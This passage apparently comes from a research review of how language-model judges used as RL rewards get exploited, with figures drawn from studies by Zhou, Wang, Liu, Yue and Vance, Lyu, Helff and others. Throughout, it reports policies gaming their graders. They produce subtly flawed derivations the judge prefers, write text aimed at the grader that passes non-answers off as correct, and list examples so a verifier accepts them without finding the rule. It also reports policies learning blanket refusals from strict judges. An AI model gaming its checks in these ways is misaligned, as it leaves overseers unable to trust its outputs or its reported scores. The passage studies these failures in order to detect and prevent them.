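In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), 100 GRPO steps with an ordinary judge that saw no reference answers raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 72.2% to 75.5%. Accuracy rose to 76.8% with a judge whose confidence was better calibrated, to 76.9% with the answer key and to only 72.8% with random rewards. The difference between the two judges was within the margin of error, but both did better than random rewards. These figures average four samples per problem, so sharpening may account for part of the gains, including those from the answer key. The run is still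 a counterexample to any claim that rewards from a judge without reference answers raise only approval. The policy's high starting accuracy may have helped, since Zhou's account predicts that exploitation is greatest where a policy is often wrong.

### How deeply a policy fools its judge

Wang measured the depth of exploitation as the rise in the judge's false-positive rate divided by the share of wrong answers the judge originally rejected. With the 7B Qwen judge and the 1.5B policy, the false-positive rate rose from 22% to an average of 54% in steps 101 to 150. The judge had originally rejected 78% of wrong answers, so the depth is (54 − 22) ÷ 78, or 41%.

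The more accurate a judge was at the start, the less deeply policies fooled it. Across the twelve pairs, the rank correlation between depth and the judge's initial AUC was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each model family, the larger judge was also fooled less deeply. But size predicted depth poorly across families. For the 0.5B policy, the depth was 37% with a Qwen judge, 67% with a Llama judge and 85% with an OLMo judge, all of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

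A competing explanation is that exploitation depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. Wang defined this lead as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. Since there were only two policies, the lead varies mostly with the judge's AUC. Twelve judge-policy pairs are too few to separate the two explanations, for either the depth or the speed of exploitation. The pairs also share judges and policies, so they provide less evidence than twelve independent pairs would.

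Two comparisons that Wang chose in advance count against the competing explanation. In one, the 0.5B policy with the 3B judge had the larger lead to overcome, but it reached a depth of 50% about 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge.

### Judges that reason before they score

The 5 + 8 + 28 error suggests that a judge might do better if it worked through a solution before giving a verdict. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that reason with judges that score immediately, on general instructions outside mathematics. These instructions had no answer key, so they used GPT-OSS-120B's scores, from 0 to 9, as the standard of quality and fine-tuned Qwen3 models to reproduce them. They then used these smaller judges to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and had GPT-OSS-120B score the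 policies' responses to new instructions.

Judges that scored without reasoning first failed at every size from 1.7B to 14B. Most policies trained with them eventually got the maximum score from their own judge while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. With larger judges, the GPT-OSS-120B scores peaked higher and fell later. With 4B and 8B reasoning judges, these scores kept rising, most steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

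Liu and colleagues read the outputs of their best policy and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. It had learned to write text aimed at the grader, presenting a non-answer as the right response. GPT-OSS-120B kept giving this text high scores even after they rewrote its instructions to warn against such text. The policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

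The reasoning judges' apparent success was therefore an exploit that also worked on the stronger model chosen to measure it, so that model was not an external check. In mathematics, an answer key would have shown the collapse in accuracy. Wang's runs, which lasted at most 250 steps, and the one in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, which lasted 100, were also too short to reveal an exploit that takes 700 steps to appear.

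A judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on fixed responses poorly predicted how GPT-OSS-120B would rate the policies trained against that judge. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14B judge that scored immediately reached 87.8, or 89.7 with a rubric for each instruction. Policies exploited both versions in ways that GPT-OSS-120B detected. The 4B reasoning judge reached only 85.9, but GPT-OSS-120B rated its policies highly. The reasoning judges' training explained part of the difference. Judges trained to copy GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning produced policies that it rated highly, while those trained only to match its scores did not. Copying the reasoning may also have passed on the weakness that the policies later exploited, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

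### Small models and short verdicts

The main objection to the mathematical results is that they come from weak set-ups. Zhou used models of up to 14 billion parameters and suppressed the policy's reasoning. Wang's policies were even smaller, and the judges could answer with only one word.

Model size alone doesn't explain the failures. The successful Countdown runs used models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. When Zhou repeated the GSM8K experiment with four sizes of Qwen3, the gap after training was 64 points for the 1.7B model and 53 for the 14B one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a policy in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash and a weaker frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The policy quickly learned to exploit the judge, and learned faster with an even weaker judge. Adding a second model that criticised the solutions kept the judge reliable throughout training,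 so the judge could evidently take errors into account once the second model pointed them out.

The objection about suppressed reasoning is stronger, given how small Zhou's gap was when the policy wrote out its work. Zhou's experiment with programming problems partly answers it. Qwen3-1.7B reasoned at length, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them itself. When Zhou picked the program that the judge rated highest, the judge's approval exceeded the unit-test pass rate by 59 points, compared with 20 points for a single program. The pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. The experiment involved no training, but it shows that a policy that reasons freely can produce errors that its judge prefers. This policy was also wrong about 70% of the time, so the experiment can't show what happens when full reasoning makes a policy mostly right.

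Short verdicts probably made the mathematical results worse. Wang's judges couldn't redo an addition in the space they had, and Zhou's judge rejected nearly all of the same errors when it had to write its own answer first. Liu and colleagues' experiments show that reasoning before a verdict doesn't guarantee a reliable reward, but their tasks had no answer to recompute. None of these mathematical runs combined a strong policy, hard problems and a judge that reasons at length. The short verdicts are a good reason not to expect gaps of 74 points in such a run, but these results don't show how large the gap would be.

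### Predicting exploitation before training

If exploitation depends on the judge's errors and the policy's tendencies, measuring both should give some warning of it. Zhou reports that the risk score described earlier, the judge's initial false-positive rate times the policy's error rate, correctly ranks settings by how severe the exploitation is, across answer formats, model families and policies.

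It doesn't rank the four sizes of Qwen3 correctly:

| Policy and judge | Risk score | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.55 | 64 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.45 | 61 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.30 | 62 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.35 | 53 points |

The 8B model has the lowest risk score but the second-largest gap. Its judge was the strictest at the start, accepting 44% of wrong answers, but accepted 93% after training. The risk score is also the share of all answers that the judge wrongly accepts before training, so it largely measures a gap that already exists. It can distinguish settings with many errors from settings with few, but a low initial false-positive rate is not good evidence that the judge will keep rejecting wrong answers during training.

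Wang compared many possible predictors on eight pairs. The slope relating the judge's raw score to correctness best matched the depth of exploitation, with a correlation of 0.95. For a stricter test, Wang recorded the slope's predictions before training the 0.5B policy with three new judges. The slope ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while AUC ordered all three correctly. A random ranking of three judges is correct one time in six, so the test couldn't show that either predictor works. The slope's weaker performance on new judges is unsurprising, because the best of many predictors on eight pairs probably did well partly by luck.

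Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked a narrower question and got a clearer answer. They tried to predict which of a judge's known flaws a policy would exploit first. Their judges saw a reference answer, but still sometimes accepted responses with no mathematics in them, such as a bare claim to be correct. For each of 14 such patterns, they calculated its exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses with the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for the pattern

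In one run with 256 responses per step, the policy produced one pattern in 2.1% of responses and the judge accepted 61% of those, so about 3.3 responses per step were rewarded. The judge accepted a second pattern 90% of the time, but the policy produced it in only 0.6% of responses, so about 1.4 per step were rewarded. The policy exploited the first pattern earlier, although the judge accepted the second at a higher rate.

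Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in only 6. Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten further runs. The predictions were right in all six runs in which only two patterns were common, and in three of the four in which a rule blocked one pattern. Judges with higher general accuracy were not exploited less often. A verifier with a balanced accuracy of 97.9% was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, at 93.3%, was exploited in one of three.

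All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The judges accepted about a fifth of responses there, compared with about two-thirds on easy problems, so GRPO gave each accepted exploit about 2.6 times the advantage of an accepted response on an easy problem. The earlier example of a lone false acceptance among eight solutions shows the same effect.

Exposure doesn't account for how often the judge accepts other solutions. In the earlier table of three kinds of solution, obvious errors and subtle flaws have the same exposure, but only the subtle flaws pass more often than the average solution, so GRPO reinforces only them. Lyu and colleagues also tested a score that subtracts the judge's average acceptance rate from its acceptance rate for the pattern, which separated exploited patterns from the rest slightly better than exposure did. Neither score predicts what happens after the first exploit.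 In several runs, another pattern, which the judge accepted more often, later overtook the first.

On its own, Lyu and colleagues' policy produced these patterns in only 19 of about 175,000 responses, so they added the patterns to the fine-tuning data to make them common enough to study. Runs without the added patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues also tested only one policy model, with 1.5 billion parameters. The method would be harder to apply to reference-free judging, because an auditor has to specify each pattern before counting it. A program can easily recognise a response with no mathematics in it, but the wrong plans that fooled Wang's judges have no shared wording to search for.

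## Which of a judge's errors spread to new questions

When a judge rewards a mistake, the policy may memorise that one answer, which does little harm elsewhere, or learn a habit that it applies to new problems. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) measured both effects in 814 training runs.

The policies, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered short factual questions from memory or replied "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run trained a policy with GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions, with a penalty for drifting from the original model, then tested it on about 750 new questions. The rewards came from an answer key, a judge that estimated the probability that an answer was correct, or a grader with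 errors added by hand.

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised the judges' thresholds. In the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. But if a share ρ of the answers is correct and a grader accepts a smaller share A, it must reject at least 1 − A/ρ of the correct ones, however accurate it is. Llama was right 83% of the time on PopQA, one of the three question sets, so any grader that accepted 35% of its answers had to reject at least 58% of the correct ones, though which ones depended on the judge.

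### Single answers

On training questions, a judge rewarded its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so about 9% of the effect carried over. Yue and Vance also built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a code computed from the text. The policies memorised the rewarded answers to individual questions, so after training the grader accepted 83–85% of their wrong answers to training questions but only 35–36% of their wrong answers to new questions, the rate expected by chance.

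Correct verdicts carried over just as poorly to new questions. For comparison, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers per question from the untrained policy and had it abstain as often as the trained policy did, on the questions where its answers agreed least. On a scale where a correct answer earns 100 points and an abstention 50, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline. Policies trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained with a judge that saw the correct answers scored 1.0 above, but neither gain was clearly different from zero. The graders' knowledge corrected about one extra answer per hundred new questions.

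These results depend on the penalty for drifting. In two runs without that penalty, Llama's accuracy on new questions fell from 74.9% to 38.6% as it learned from a lenient judge.

### Eleven rejected capitals

The PopQA training set contained 17 questions about the capitals of states that no longer exist. Llama answered 12 correctly before training, but the strict Qwen3.5-9B judge rejected 11 of those answers. The judge rated them plausible, but its threshold was a probability of 0.98, and it gave "Rome" only 0.96 for the Roman Republic. After training on these verdicts, Llama refused to name 98% of 187 other former-state capitals but only 1% of 65 present-day capitals, all of which it had named correctly before training.

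Under GRPO, rejecting correct answers teaches a model to abstain. Suppose seven of eight replies give the right capital, the judge rejects them all, and the eighth is "I don't know". The correct answers each get a reward of 0 and the abstention gets 0.5, so their advantages are −0.38 and +2.65. A lone false acceptance produces the same values. This explains why the model learns to abstain on the training question, but not why the abstention spreads to questions about other former states.

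Part of the loss came from strictness. When Yue and Vance rejected correct answers at random until the policy abstained as often as under the strict judges, Llama abstained on 50% of the former-state capitals it had known and Qwen on 19%. To isolate the effect of the twelve verdicts, they copied a judge's rejections into a fixed list and changed only the entries for those twelve correct answers. They did this with a strict list and with a lenient one that accepted as many answers as the answer key.

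| Rejected, out of the twelve | Llama refuses, strict list | Qwen refuses, strict list | Llama refuses, lenient list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% | 5% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% | not tested |
| 8 | 91% | 81% | not tested |
| 12 | 97% | 76% | 90% |

The lenient test is stronger because little else was pushing the policy to abstain. In all three runs where the twelve answers were rejected, the policy ended up refusing at least 79% of the questions about capitals of former states, compared with at most 13% in the three runs where they were accepted. Verdicts on twelve of the 750 training questions therefore caused the loss of these answers.

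Real judges at that leniency had less consistent effects. On average, two of the four judges led Llama to refuse 42% and 38% of the former-state capital questions, while the other two led it to refuse 3% and 7%. Refusal rates in individual runs with the first two judges ranged from 10% to 68%.

The new questions also had the same wording as 142 of the 750 training questions, "What is the capital of X?", so a policy could have learned the rule from a familiar template. Results from a second category, "In what country is X?", make it less likely that the effect is peculiar to former states. On fresh questions that Llama had answered correctly almost every time, policies trained with strict judges refused 83%, compared with 42% after equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. But when the judges were as lenient as the answer key, they removed no more of this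 category than random rejections did.

### From a doubt to a rule

A strict judge based on OLMo-2 rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy trained with this judge refused to answer 89% of the questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. When trained with each of the four strict judges, Llama withheld 62–95% of the former-state answers that its own judge would have accepted.

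One explanation is that the policy recognises the kind of question but can't reproduce the judge's finer distinctions. If the judge rejects 84% of correct answers of one kind, a correct answer earns 0.16 on average, less than the 0.5 for abstaining. At a rejection rate of 46%, it earns 0.54, so answering is slightly better. A policy that chose the better option for each kind would always abstain on the first and always answer the second. The actual policies didn't follow this rule exactly. A formula based on expected reward failed to predict the differences between judges, and Qwen usually refused fewer former-state capitals than its judge rejected, though it still refused 31–58% of those the judge accepted.

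The loss did not show up in accuracy or abstention rates. Per 100 new questions, policies trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 answers they had known, and policies that abstained equally often after random rejections withheld 26.6. The totals were similar, but the judges changed which answers the policies gave up. In the lenient test with hand-set verdicts, Llama abstained on 8% of new PopQA questions when the grader accepted the twelve answers and on 6% when the grader rejected them, although in the second case Llama had given up nearly a whole category.

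Combining five judges by majority vote did not help, because the judges shared the relevant error, as the panels in self-play did. The vote separated correct from wrong answers better than its individual members did, with an AUC of 0.96 on Qwen's answers and 0.90 on Llama's. But at the same strictness, it rejected eleven of the twelve training answers for Qwen and ten for Llama, and the policies refused to give 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals, respectively.

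The policies could still name most of the capitals of former states that they had refused to give. When Yue and Vance blocked "I don't know" and its variants, Llama named 95% of these capitals and Qwen named 90%.

### The policy's own vote as a reward

If training passes on so little of a grader's knowledge, a grader with no more knowledge than the policy might do almost as well. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key, and otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". Across six combinations of policy and question set, policies trained this way scored on average 0.2 points below those trained with the real answer key, with an interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. Llama refused to name 11% of the capitals of former states that it could name before training, and Qwen 9%, compared with 98% and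 82% under the strict Qwen3.5-9B judge.

The comparison makes the model's own vote look slightly better than it is, because the answer key for NQ-open, one of the question sets, was faulty. The key compared text and rejected 37–39% of correct answers, and four of Qwen's six runs with it ended with the model abstaining on every question. The model's own vote beat this key by 2.6 points for Qwen, excluding those four runs, and by 1.1 points for Llama. On the other two sets, it averaged 1.2 points below the key.

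Most of that shortfall came from Qwen on TriviaQA, where the policy was overconfident. Its answers reached 50% accuracy only when 29 of the 32 samples agreed, so a cut-off of 20 rewarded many wrong ones. Finding a suitable cut-off requires some labelled questions. Better graders still helped, with Sonnet giving 2.0 points more than the policy's own vote and the judge with the correct answers giving 3.1 more.

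The votes came from the untrained policy, so they couldn't change during training. In many majority-vote methods, the votes come from the current policy, and its errors can feed back into the reward. *Checking the Checkers* describes one such run, in which reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps.

Voting with an option to abstain might suit mathematics problems with final answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem and found that the most frequent answers were mostly correct, the rarest were mostly wrong, and those in between were unreliable. Abstaining on the answers in between would avoid many false rewards.

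### Random errors and learnable patterns

Yue and Vance compared different kinds of error by dividing each one's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions:

| What the grader did | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepted an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 1% |
| Rejected correct answers on a random half of each question type | 4% |
| Accepted wrong answers that other judges rejected | 9% |
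| Rejected correct answers as a strict judge would | 17–27% |
| Accepted wrong answers that all the judges accept | 26% |
| Accepted long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejected most correct answers to certain question types | 77–87% |

A judge's errors spread to new questions when they are tied to something the policy can recognise in the question or in its own reply. Whether the judge wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects seems to matter less. A direct test of whether false rejections spread more than false acceptances gave a difference of 0.04 on this scale (interval −0.19 to 0.27), so it could have missed a sizeable difference in either direction.

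Egashira and colleagues found the same contrast with decimal sums, where the model had no option to abstain. Each sum appeared only once in training, so a habit could raise the reward only if it worked on new sums. Qwen3-1.7B reached 85.6% accuracy with a perfect checker and 82.2% with one that accepted half of the wrong answers at random. When the checker accepted any reply containing "Certainly", accuracy reached only 64.3%, and when the accepted word was "python", it fell to 0.6%. The policy could put "Certainly" in front of an ordinary solution, but "python" led it to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number. Accepting "python" replies only half the time removed the incentive, and the policy did not pick up the habit.

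False rejections did much less harm in these experiments when the policy could avoid them and still answer correctly. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark, Qwen dropped the mark and reached 85.2%. When it rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. Changing format or language didn't help when the judge rejected answers about former states, because a policy can't change which country a question is about. Since "I don't know" earned half a point, it was the best available response to those questions.

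A flawed method can also spread to new questions. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) set puzzles in which a model has to find the rule that decides which trains go east, such as "trains with a red car". One verifier checked only whether the answer labelled the given trains correctly, so it accepted a list of the eastbound trains. Another renamed the trains before checking, which made such lists fail. Helff and colleagues trained two identical models, one with each verifier. The share of accepted answers that would have failed the renaming check grew with the first verifier and stayed near zero with the second. Listing the trains passes the first verifier on every puzzle of this kind, and a false shortcut might similarly get many proofs past a lenient judge. Helff and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to mathematics.

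Training does not always make false acceptances more common. *Checking the Checkers* also reports a study in which faulty unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20. False acceptances did not become more frequent over 800 steps.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive when falsely accepted solutions take over. They assume exact gradients and a verifier that accepts every correct solution. Let g, h and n be the changes to the policy's parameters that would most raise the log-probability of correct, falsely accepted and rejected solutions respectively, and let q be the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. That share grows when

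(h − g) · (g − n) + q × |h − g|² > 0

The first term is positive when the changes that move the policy from rejected to correct solutions also favour false solutions over correct ones. Learning to write fuller derivations could have this effect if it also made false arguments more acceptable to the judge. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so false acceptances tend to reinforce themselves. But a sufficiently negative first term can stop false acceptances from growing, which is one way an error can remain unexploited.

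Moya and colleagues also prove that it is impossible to tell from the training record which accepted solutions are wrong, because the verdicts, and therefore the updates, would be identical if every accepted solution were correct. Detecting the errors requires some outside information about correctness.

### Gains from random rewards

Random rewards can improve a policy's accuracy even though they contain no pattern for it to learn. *Checking the Checkers* recounts that in 2025 Shao and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

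Later work disputes what the Qwen model had learned. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the apparent gain also came from the model adapting to the chat format, which had lowered its starting score. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found no such memorisation on LiveMathBench, where random or incorrect rewards raised accuracy only marginally. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

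Contamination may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found gains from random rewards in other model families too. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to the training algorithm's limit on large updates, which they say favours a model's existing behaviour. *Exploration vs Exploitation* questions this because the effect is too small to account for the gains. The experiments are hard to compare because they differed in response length, training data and learning rate.

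The dispute matters for judges because an improvement under a judge's reward doesn't prove that the policy learned from the judge's verdicts. A random-reward run with the same model and test shows how much improvement occurs anyway. In Yue and Vance's experiments, the own vote partly served as this baseline. Training on it corrected some mistakes even though it contained no information beyond the policy's own answers. Yue and Vance therefore counted only additional corrections as the other graders' contribution.

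### From capitals to derivations

Judges of mathematics may have blind spots like the one for former states. *SLMJury* (2026) found that its best small judges occasionally rejected correct competition solutions that used uncommon notation or non-standard derivations. Without a reward for abstaining, a policy would probably switch to standard methods, as Qwen did with its formatting. This would be harmless on problems that a standard method can solve, but the policy could stop solving problems that need an unusual one.

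A wrongly accepted proof technique is less certain to spread. The policy can reuse a technique, as it can a long answer or a list of trains, but the technique also has to fit the problem, and it may be harder to recognise than length or a keyword. In the experiments on predicting loopholes, the policies that learned to send responses with no mathematics exploited a loophole that fits every problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding only the final answer teaches models to guess and verify instead of deriving a result, and calls a controlled training experiment the natural follow-up.

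A program could generate thousands of problems like the earlier one with the missing solution (4, 4), in which dividing by x − y loses the solutions with x = y. The program would have a complete list of solutions to each problem, so it could detect this error from the answer alone. The policy would need to make the error often enough for it to appear in training. If it did so in 10% of its attempts, about 57% of groups of eight attempts would contain the error at least once.

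Three graders would then all give correct verdicts except on a few dozen training problems. On those, the first would also be correct, the second would accept solutions containing the division error, and the third would accept the same number of wrong solutions with unrelated errors. Varying the number of false acceptances would show how many it takes to make an error habitual.

The test should include new problems of the same form as those in training and others where the same mistake looks different. For example, dividing 2 sin x cos x = sin x by sin x loses the solutions with sin x = 0, and separating variables in dy/dx = y² loses the solution y = 0. If the second grader's policy made the error more often than the third's even on these less similar problems, the technique itself would have spread. If it did so only on problems like those in training, it would have learned a template. Asking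 the policy to check whether it had divided by zero would then test whether it had retained the knowledge, as blocking "I don't know" did for the capitals.

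## How errors add up when training repeats

Training usually repeats the same problems many times, so a misjudged solution can affect the policy more than once. The effect of a judge's mistake may cancel out, stay the same or grow, depending on what carries over from one pass to the next.

### Three kinds of replay

A training run can sample new solutions to old problems and have a frozen judge grade each solution. It can also store solutions with their verdicts and train on the same pairs again. Or it can train in rounds, using the updated policy as the judge for the next round.

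| What repeats | Effect on a random error | Effect on a consistent bias |
|---|---|---|
| The problem, with new solutions and new verdicts | Averages out | Returns on every pass, and the policy can adapt to it |
| A stored solution with its stored verdict | Returns on every pass | Returns on every pass, but only for the stored solutions |
| The whole round, with the updated policy as judge | Averages out within a round, but may influence the next judge | May grow or shrink as the judge changes |

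Suppose the judge has a 10% chance of accepting a derivation with an obvious error, and training uses that derivation ten times. If the judge gives a new verdict each time, it accepts the derivation once on average, and the nine rejections outweigh the acceptance. If training reuses a stored verdict, it has a 90% chance of penalising the derivation all ten times and a 10% chance of rewarding it all ten times. The average reward is the same in both cases, but reusing the verdict makes the variance of the total ten times as large.

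Lucky acceptances like these probably do most of their harm on the problem where they occur, because arbitrary errors barely carried over to new questions in Yue and Vance's experiments.

When a judge grades the same solution many times, its verdicts average out to its acceptance rate for that solution, which may not reflect whether the solution is correct. Suppose a judge accepts a sound derivation 80% of the time and a subtly flawed one 90% of the time. In a single comparison, it accepts only the flawed one with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% and only the sound one with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. Otherwise it gives both the same verdict, so the policy learns little from one comparison. Over 100 comparisons, the judge accepts the flawed derivation about ten more times than the sound one, because repetition averages out the noise but leaves the bias.

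Judging each stored solution a second time has a similar drawback. If a run keeps only solutions that pass twice, and the two verdicts are independent, obvious errors pass 1% of the time instead of 10%. But subtly flawed solutions pass 81% of the time and sound derivations 64%, so the flawed solutions become 1.27 times as likely to pass as the sound ones, up from 1.13 times. Repeated verdicts on the same text may also not be independent, since voting over several verdicts did not stop GPT-5 from accepting wrong olympiad proofs.

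### A model of repeated passes

The three kinds of solution in the earlier table can show how such a bias might build up. The numbers below come from a simple model, not measurements. As before, the judge accepts 80% of sound derivations, 10% of solutions with obvious errors and 90% of solutions with subtle flaws.

Many training methods maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy. He and colleagues use the known result that, under the best policy for this objective, each solution's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(reward/β). A smaller β allows larger changes from the reference policy.

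With β = 0.1, one pass multiplies the probability of sound derivations by e⁸, of obvious errors by e¹ and of subtle flaws by e⁹, before rescaling. If each pass uses the latest policy as its reference, the shares change as follows:

| Passes | Sound (accuracy) | Obvious errors | Subtle flaws | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 49% |
| 1 | 79% | under 0.1% | 21% | 82% |
| 2 | 58% | 0% | 42% | 84% |
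| 3 | 33% | 0% | 67% | 87% |
| 4 | 15% | 0% | 85% | 88% |

Accuracy rises at first because the first pass almost eliminates obvious errors, which become about 1,100 times rarer relative to sound derivations. Subtle flaws become 2.7 times more common relative to sound derivations, but sound derivations start out ten times as common as subtle flaws, so they gain most of the probability that the obvious errors lose.

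After the first pass, no obvious errors are left to remove. Each further pass multiplies the ratio of subtly flawed derivations to sound ones by 2.7, so it rises from about 0.27 to 0.74, 2.0 and then 5.5.

Between the first and fourth passes, the judge's approval rate rises by six percentage points while accuracy falls by 63, so approval would give little warning of the decline. An audit after the first pass would find a gap of only 3.5 points between the approval rate and true accuracy. By then, however, the judge's discrimination, its ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, would already have fallen from 0.62 to −0.10 as the obvious errors disappeared.

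The long-run result depends on whether the judge accepts sound derivations or subtly flawed ones more often. If it accepted subtle flaws 70% of the time instead of 90%, accuracy would reach 96% after one pass and 99% after two. If it accepted them as often as sound derivations, accuracy would rise to 91% and stay there. Repeated training can therefore turn a small difference between the two acceptance rates into a large difference in accuracy.

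### A penalty tied to the original policy

The decline in the table occurs only if the reference policy changes between passes. If the penalty always compares the policy with the original one, the best policy is the one after the first pass, with 79% accuracy and 82% acceptance. Once training reaches that policy, more passes do not shift it further toward solutions with subtle flaws.

Keeping the reference fixed limits the drift, but how much depends on β. Four passes with a moving reference and β = 0.1 have the same effect as training to the optimum with a fixed reference and β = 0.025, because the exponents add up. Training with that weaker penalty would therefore also end at 15% accuracy, even with a fixed reference. The highest accuracy for any fixed β in this model is about 84%, at β = 0.19, but finding that value would require knowing the true accuracy.

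This simplified model assumes that every pass reaches the optimum, that the acceptance rate for each kind of solution stays the same, and that the policy never produces a fourth kind. Real training takes small steps and can stall, as Shang and colleagues showed, so a pass in the model doesn't correspond to a fixed number of training steps.

### Five rounds of self-judging

Zhou ran the closest test of repeated self-judging on mathematics, extending the two-round experiment on word problems to five rounds, each with new answers and new verdicts. On 128 held-out problems, the judge's acceptance rate rose to about 0.9 and stayed there. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.4 percentage points over three runs, but the standard deviation was 3.5, so there was no clear gain or loss.

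The high acceptance rate resembles the later passes of the model, but accuracy did not fall sharply as it does there. One likely reason is that this judge never accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones. In the two-round run with the most detailed results, it accepted about 96% of correct answers both before and after training, and 91% of wrong ones by the end. The policy could get more answers accepted by making its wrong answers more acceptable to the judge, but not by replacing correct answers with wrong ones.

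The lack of an initial rise is harder to explain. In the model, half of the solutions are assumed to be sound, whereas Zhou's policy was right only about 20% of the time. On problems the policy never solved, training had no sound answer to favour. The method may also have been too weak to improve the policy much, as the run with a perfect reward suggested.

### Convergence on the policy's own vote

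Majority vote is a better-studied example of a judge that changes with the policy. When the votes come from the current policy, each update can strengthen the majority that sets the next reward.

Suppose the majority answer to a problem stays the same at every iteration of this process and its probability always rises. Then, as He and colleagues prove, that probability converges to 1, and the probability of all other answers eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per iteration. In the limit, the policy writes only solutions that end in the initial majority answer, in the same proportions as the original policy did.

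For example, suppose 40% of solutions share the majority answer and β = 1. If every iteration reaches the optimum for its reward and the next one starts from there, this share rises to 64%, 83%, 93% and then 97%. The policy becomes more accurate if the initial majority is right and confidently wrong if it isn't. A majority vote would do well on the problem in the table of three kinds if the sound derivations agree on the right answer. They make up half of the solutions, so training on the vote would move the policy toward them, while training on the judge's verdicts would move it away.

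The theorem's conclusion is stronger than its assumptions support. A probability can rise at every step and still level off below 1, as in the sequence 0.50, 0.55, 0.575, ..., which approaches 0.60. The stated rate holds for an idealised process in which each iteration reaches its optimum. He and colleagues acknowledge that real training moves only partway at each step, so e^(−1/β) is better understood as a limit on the speed of sharpening.

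Their theory covers rewards based on majority vote and on the policy's confidence, and excludes general self-rewarding methods, in which a model scores its own responses. The theorem therefore supports the idea that repeated training concentrates a policy on whatever the reward ranks highest, but it can't show how a written verdict will rank derivations.

To observe sharpening on single problems, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems, repeating each problem 100 times. The reward was the model's confidence in the words it generated. In 22 cases, training only made the model more certain of the answer it already gave, right or wrong. Training corrected two wrong answers and made one correct answer wrong. The outcome mostly depended on whether the solution with the highest reward tended to be right.

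### From sharpening to collapse

On larger sets of problems, sharpening led to collapse. He et al. trained the same model on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, with majority vote as the reward. Early in training, its accuracy on three competition benchmarks matched or exceeded that of a model trained with the answer key. Benchmark accuracy then fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

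They compared five rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. Performance declined most slowly with majority vote and self-certainty, which rewards the policy for predictions far from uniform. A reward equal to the probability of the whole solution made answers too short, because every additional token lowers that probability. Two rewards for low uncertainty led to repetitive text, since repeated words are easy to predict. Performance eventually got worse in almost every setting, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

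In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found a similar rise and fall when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using majority votes over 32 solutions as the reward. On two easier training sets, the best results were about as good as those from training with an answer key. On DAPO, a harder set, average accuracy on three competition tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Training for more than two passes on MATH, one of the easier sets, also ended in collapse.

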